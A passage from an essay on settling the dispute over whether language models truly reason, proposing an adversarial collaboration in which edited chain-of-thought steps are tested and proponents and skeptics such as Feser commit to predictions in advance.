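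The process skeptic's position is riskier than it looks because even small models usually follow an edited step in simple lookup problems. Anyone who predicts a rate of 40% or less is therefore betting that longer plans are different. A process skeptic who doubts that they are could rely on the retrieval program alone. If he lost, he could object that the program was too crude and that a neural network retrieves more general patterns. This might be true, but since he built the program himself, he would need to build a better one to maintain the objection.

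A proponent whose model failed couldn't blame the prompt, because he wrote it. He could still say that the token limit was too low or that a newer model would pass, though the neutral team could test the newer model on new puzzles. Access may be a bigger obstacle, because an outsider would have to edit raw chains of thought, which the leading companies keep private. Open models would be easier to use, but an open model's failure wouldn't refute a claim about the best closed ones.

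Searle's followers couldn't sign as opponents, since they would accept no result as evidence that a program reasons. Heterodox Academy's *The Adversarial Collaboration Method for Research and Scholarship* (2026) warns that the method is likely to work less well when people disagree about concepts or about what counts as valid evidence. It adds that such disputes may still contain factual claims that both sides can test. Feser, for example, could sign a narrower agreement without changing his view of what reasoning is. He would predict how often the edits will make the model fail, and promise to stop citing such failures as evidence if the model does as well as people.
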